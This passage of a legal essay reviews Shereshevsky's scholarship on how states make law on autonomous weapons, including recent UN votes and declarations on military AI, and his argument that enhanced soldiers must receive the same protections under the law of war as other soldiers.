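The wording they preferred also fits his account. By Thursday, the draft suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would add rules only "where necessary". Such a text would be an agreed interpretation of IHL. If the states finish one by 2028 and leave it non-binding, they will have produced the kind of informal text he expected, after more than a decade of talks about a treaty.

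His explanation has proved less accurate than his prediction. He thought uncertainty would make states slow to take positions, but many have since taken one. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty does, and some governments may have voted yes because it had no consequences for them. Still, the 98 states that asked for a binding instrument were no longer waiting to see how the technology would develop.

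The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2025. Between the votes, its government changed, but its technological lead changed little. The later text also called more strongly for negotiations, which may explain part of the change in its vote. Unequal technology gives a leading state a reason to resist limits, but it can't easily explain why that state's resistance varies from year to year.

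The non-binding declarations on military AI give him mixed support. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for armies to test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, but it bans nothing. The United States, a powerful state that dislikes the ICRC's proposals, wrote a milder text of its own, as *Back in the Game* predicts.

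But informal agreement has also become harder to reach. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, though China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. Shereshevsky had warned that informal law-making would be difficult in this field. But he explains the turn to informal texts mainly by the difficulty of making treaties, and here those two countries were avoiding both.

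### The case for a treaty

Some supporters still hope for a treaty inside the CCW. The September text suggests that rival states can agree on what they are discussing, and the 2028 instrument could still become a protocol. Many states favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, which would let the military powers keep most of what they want. China has said it could support a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them. States could probably agree to a protocol on those terms, and it would confirm Watts's point that states give up weapons they don't need.

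Løvold thinks states that are serious about protecting people must now go elsewhere. One option is the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, but supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. The 98 states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could do something similar, or hold their own conference, as the opponents of landmines did.

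Such a treaty would prove Shereshevsky's forecast wrong as he worded it, but his reasons would still hold if Russia and the United States did not join. Supporters reply that a ban can influence even states that never join, by stigmatizing the weapon and making allies and manufacturers wary of it. The landmine treaty long seemed their best example. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted the option of using mines on their own borders.

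## Should the law treat enhanced soldiers like other soldiers?

Shereshevsky wrote *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* a year before his article on new military technologies, when states had hardly discussed human enhancement. In it, he asks whether the law may treat soldiers more harshly because drugs or implants have made them more capable. He argues that it may not, with a possible exception for proportionality. Under what he calls a "one-directional approach", the law may consider people's weaknesses to protect them better, but not their strengths to protect them less.

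Shereshevsky begins with the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where Britain opposed a ban on expanding bullets, which widen on impact and cause larger wounds. Sir John Ardagh, a British military adviser, said that a soldier in a "civilized war" withdraws after a small bullet wounds him, while a "savage" keeps advancing. The next speaker, Arthur Raffalovich, replied that "both are men who deserve the same treatment". Shereshevsky expects governments to make arguments like Ardagh's about soldiers who feel less pain, although he accepts that discrimination law doesn't treat enhanced soldiers as it treats racial groups.

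### What counts as enhancement

International law has no formal definition of an enhanced soldier. Shereshevsky borrows one from the philosopher Patrick Lin and colleagues, who count any effort to improve a person's abilities beyond what health requires. Glasses restore normal sight, so they don't qualify, but an implant that lets a soldier see infrared light does. He discusses three kinds:

| Kind | What it does | Use or development when he wrote |
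|---|---|---|
| Biochemical | Drugs keep soldiers awake or reduce fear | Both sides used amphetamine-type stimulants in the Second World War, and several armed forces had reportedly approved the drug modafinil for some operations |
| Cybernetic | Brain implants or electrodes on the scalp connect a soldier to machines or other people | A US Defense Department study group expected soldiers to control drones this way |
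| Prosthetic | Devices improve the body, including eyes, ears and muscles | The same group forecast infrared vision and hearing beyond the human range |

Coffee and military training are harder to classify. Shereshevsky thinks these borderline cases matter little because his argument also covers ordinary soldiers with unusual abilities.

He limits the argument to modest enhancements in the near future and says that armies mostly of radically altered people would require a new analysis. The limit is sensible, since the most ambitious projects have had trouble. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, US Special Operations Command planned a bulletproof, armed suit that would make its wearer stronger, then announced in February 2019 that the original concept was not feasible.

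In *Enhanced Soldiers and Some General Thoughts on Technology in Warfare*, a Federmann Cyber Security Center blog post, Shereshevsky fears that talk of Robocop will distract lawyers from soldiers with smaller enhancements. He compares this with the debate on military AI, in which scholars concentrated on fully autonomous weapons and gave much less attention to other uses of AI that armies were about to adopt.

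### What equal application covers

IHL applies equally to aggressor and victim, so German soldiers in the Second World War had the same protections under it as Allied soldiers. It also applies regardless of the sides' relative strength, so the same rules bound Russia and Georgia in 2008. *The equal application of the laws of war* defends the principle by arguing that giving more rights to the side with the better cause would be "impossible to implement effectively".

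This principle applies between the two sides in a war, but Shereshevsky also has to compare soldiers within one army, so he relies on a second idea, substantive equality, which allows different treatment to reduce a disadvantage. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, requires separate dormitories for women and suitable care for prisoners with medical needs, and it grants officers privileges. But according to the ICRC's 2020 commentary, privileges for some prisoners never excuse treating others below the Convention's standards. Shereshevsky finds the same pattern across the law of war and, apart from proportionality, knows of no rule that allows harsher treatment of soldiers because they are more capable.

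### Weapons designed for enhanced soldiers

In a 2016 article, the legal scholars Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner suggested that, under the general ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, a weapon designed to stop enhanced soldiers might be lawful even if it would be unlawful against ordinary ones. Shereshevsky replies that an army couldn't confine such a weapon to its intended targets. The law doesn't require enhanced soldiers to wear a distinguishing mark, and many of them, such as those with better eyesight, would feel pain as much as anyone else. This reply would be weaker if a weapon could reliably detect the relevant enhancement before firing.

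Blinding lasers raise a harder problem because the treaty banning them refers to "unenhanced vision". It defines this as the naked eye, or the eye with corrective devices. Suppose a soldier has implants that let her see infrared light, and an enemy laser designed to disable them will inevitably blind her for life. Dinniss and Kleffner think the ban probably doesn't protect her. Shereshevsky argues that it does:

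1. Treaty interpretation considers a treaty's purpose as well as its words, and this treaty aims to prevent permanent blindness.
2. Its drafters referred to "unenhanced vision" because they wanted to exclude lasers used against optical devices. Nothing indicates that they considered enhancements that are part of a soldier's body.
3. Louise Doswald-Beck, who led the ICRC's efforts to ban the lasers, argued that even the exception for attacks on optical equipment doesn't permit deliberately blinding someone who is using binoculars.
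4. A laser that must blind the soldier in order to disable her implants also blinds her deliberately, so the ban should cover it.

The third step especially helps his argument, because a soldier can't set aside enhanced eyesight as she can binoculars. Still, the word "unenhanced" fits his reading poorly, and a state that wanted to use such a laser would rely on that word. The text is less clear about a soldier whose sight has improved through a drug, because she still sees with the naked eye.

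### When an attack also endangers civilians

He leaves open one exception, for proportionality. Commanders may accept more incidental harm to civilians when they attack a general than when they attack a private, because killing the general brings a greater military advantage. An enhanced soldier could also be a more valuable target, especially if she is expensive and hard to replace.

Shereshevsky leans against giving enhanced soldiers extra weight. Lawyers already struggle to compare the value of a sniper, a scout and a sergeant, and attackers often won't know who is enhanced. A state could exploit that uncertainty to justify more civilian deaths. But he would allow extra weight in some cases, such as when the target is a separate unit of enhanced soldiers that gives its army a significant advantage. Giving extra weight would mainly put civilians at greater risk, so the danger of abuse is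 a better reason for caution than equality between soldiers.

### Prisoners who need less sleep

Enhanced prisoners can have additional needs, such as constant maintenance of an implant, and scholars generally agree that captors must address them. If the camp can't provide the care, the captors may have to send the prisoner home early. The one-directional approach permits this because it improves the prisoner's treatment.

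The law on interrogation is harder to apply to enhanced soldiers. The Convention Against Torture defines torture partly by "severe pain or suffering", but doesn't specify whether severity depends on the victim. The European Court of Human Rights and other bodies consider the victim's age, sex and health. By the same reasoning, treatment that would be unlawful for a weaker prisoner could arguably be lawful for an enhanced soldier because she is stronger.

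Sleep deprivation is the main example. Military researchers have wanted for years to reduce soldiers' need for sleep, and Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (2013) described a project to let a sailor work all week without any. Dinniss and Kleffner suggest that keeping a soldier with this kind of enhancement awake may not be inhuman treatment if it has no significant ill effects. Shereshevsky admits that this is intuitive, but he objects, mainly because of the consequences of letting captors decide which prisoners can bear more. He adapts arguments that the legal scholar Oren Gross made against allowing torture to find a hidden bomb.

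Captors may be wrong about whether a prisoner is enhanced, what the enhancement does or how well it works. Dinniss herself later warned that they might overestimate a prisoner's resilience. Captors might need medical tests to measure a prisoner's resistance to pain accurately, and those tests would be inhuman or degrading.

An exception could also spread to ordinary prisoners who seem tough, and secrecy would make this hard to detect. Shereshevsky cites a study of British investigations into alleged torture and inhuman treatment by soldiers in Iraq. The Ministry of Defence closed "many hundreds" of them because it judged the alleged treatment not severe enough. He also reports that more than 1,200 complaints about Israeli security interrogations between 2001 and 2019 produced no indictments. The British example is more relevant because interrogators would have to make the same judgement about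 severity with an enhanced prisoner. The Israeli figure shows weak accountability, but not that an exception spread.

Shereshevsky adds that courts have considered individual differences almost entirely to extend protection. This supports his view that existing law already follows the one-directional approach. But courts have had little reason to consider prisoners engineered to resist pain or sleeplessness, so their decisions are limited evidence of how they would treat such prisoners.

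### Fear of the "other"

Shereshevsky worries partly about what people would learn from a rule allowing harsher treatment of enhanced soldiers. He imagines a silent video of a police officer beating someone who feels less pain. Viewers would probably assume that the beating was unlawful. Permitting it could make beating seem more acceptable to those who take part, which could do damage even if the victim felt nothing.

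He also thinks that people could easily see enhanced soldiers as a separate group, or even as less than human. His examples from popular culture include *Gattaca*, a film about tension between ordinary people and those with selected genes, and *X-Men*, in which the law sometimes discriminates against mutants. One mutant, Wolverine, is a product of human enhancement. The main concern in such stories is usually discrimination against the unenhanced, but they often show resentment of the enhanced too. The scholar Ioana Puscas suggests that armies may divide into two classes of soldier and that resentment may lead to more cruelty towards enhanced enemies.

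We can't learn from films how real soldiers will behave, and Shereshevsky accepts that this argument depends on how society reacts to enhancement. His approach could also cause some resentment, because it allows extra care for enhanced prisoners. But that risk is easier to accept than a rule that lets captors hurt them.

### What enhanced soldiers might owe

Greater ability could also bring heavier duties. Some scholars argue that armies with precision weapons must use them when doing so would spare civilians. By the same reasoning, an army might have to send enhanced soldiers if they made fewer mistakes. Shereshevsky raises this possibility without endorsing a general duty. He prefers to leave the question of whether armies should use enhanced soldiers at all to weapons law and bioethics, which can cover the soldiers' own interests, including whether they consented.

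Enhancement may complicate criminal guilt. A drug could affect a soldier's mental state, and a brain interface could direct a machine through processes she isn't conscious of. If a commander could control a subordinate remotely, responsibility would probably pass to the commander.

Shereshevsky expects enhancement to help in prosecuting some war crimes, a point he thinks earlier writers missed. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders can be responsible for crimes that they "should have known" their forces were committing. If a soldier's implants sent live data to her commander while she shot prisoners, the commander could hardly claim not to have known.

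### Can a soldier be a weapon?

Shereshevsky sets this question aside, but it affects whether armies may use enhanced soldiers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". If an enhanced soldier counts as one of these, the state must carry out this review and can't lawfully use her in ways it finds to be prohibited. *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013) also discusses whether enhancements could count as biological weapons, which a separate treaty bans.

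Rain Liivoja and Luke Chircop rejected the biological-weapon argument in 2018 and argued that enhanced soldiers are generally not weapons. They thought that putting people with moral agency in the same category as instruments distorted the law. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* quotes passages in which they allowed an exception if enhancement erases a soldier's free will and makes her "a mere automaton". They also accepted that a soldier can become a "means of warfare" when she is physically integrated with a weapon.

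Koecke goes further in *Merging man and machine*, arguing that a soldier who fires a weapon through a brain-computer interface becomes a means of warfare, and carries out an Article 36 review on that basis. Sharp (2022), in *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, argues that some enhancements make a soldier both a warfighter and a weapon. Mahaseth (2026), in *Means, Methods, and Machines*, asks how the review duty applies to something partly human and partly technological.

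A state could avoid much of the difficulty by reviewing the drug or implant and its intended use, without classifying the person as a weapon. Liivoja and Chircop's exception would then matter mainly in extreme cases. Even if lawyers classified a soldier as a means of warfare, she would still be a human being after capture, and the classification would not justify torturing her.

### Do equal protections favour strong states?

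When Shereshevsky presented the article, audiences also repeatedly objected that enhancement benefits powerful states, so perhaps the law should discourage it, even by treating enhanced soldiers more harshly. He replies in his Federmann Cyber Security Center post that this would punish individuals for the power of their state. He also thinks enhanced soldiers might make fewer mistakes and so reduce unnecessary suffering.

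The first reply is convincing, particularly if soldiers have little real choice about enhancement. But it doesn't remove the inequality, and he accepts that the law of war can address unequal power only to a limited extent. Weaker sides have also used enhancement. Sharma and Jha (2025) write in *Super Soldiers* that local fighters in colonial wars took stimulants and hallucinogens before facing Western armies.

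### An article that takes part in law-making

In *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, Shereshevsky doesn't take sides on what the rules should be, but in the 2021 article he argues for a particular rule. He says there that scholars have a chance to influence the law on enhanced soldiers before states have taken positions. By his own later definition, this makes the article an attempt at informal law-making.

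It also uses one of the techniques he describes by presenting the one-directional approach partly as a pattern already in the law. The evidence for that pattern is strongest in the treatment of prisoners, where the Geneva Convention sets a minimum for everyone, and weaker for blinding lasers, where the treaty's own wording counts against it.
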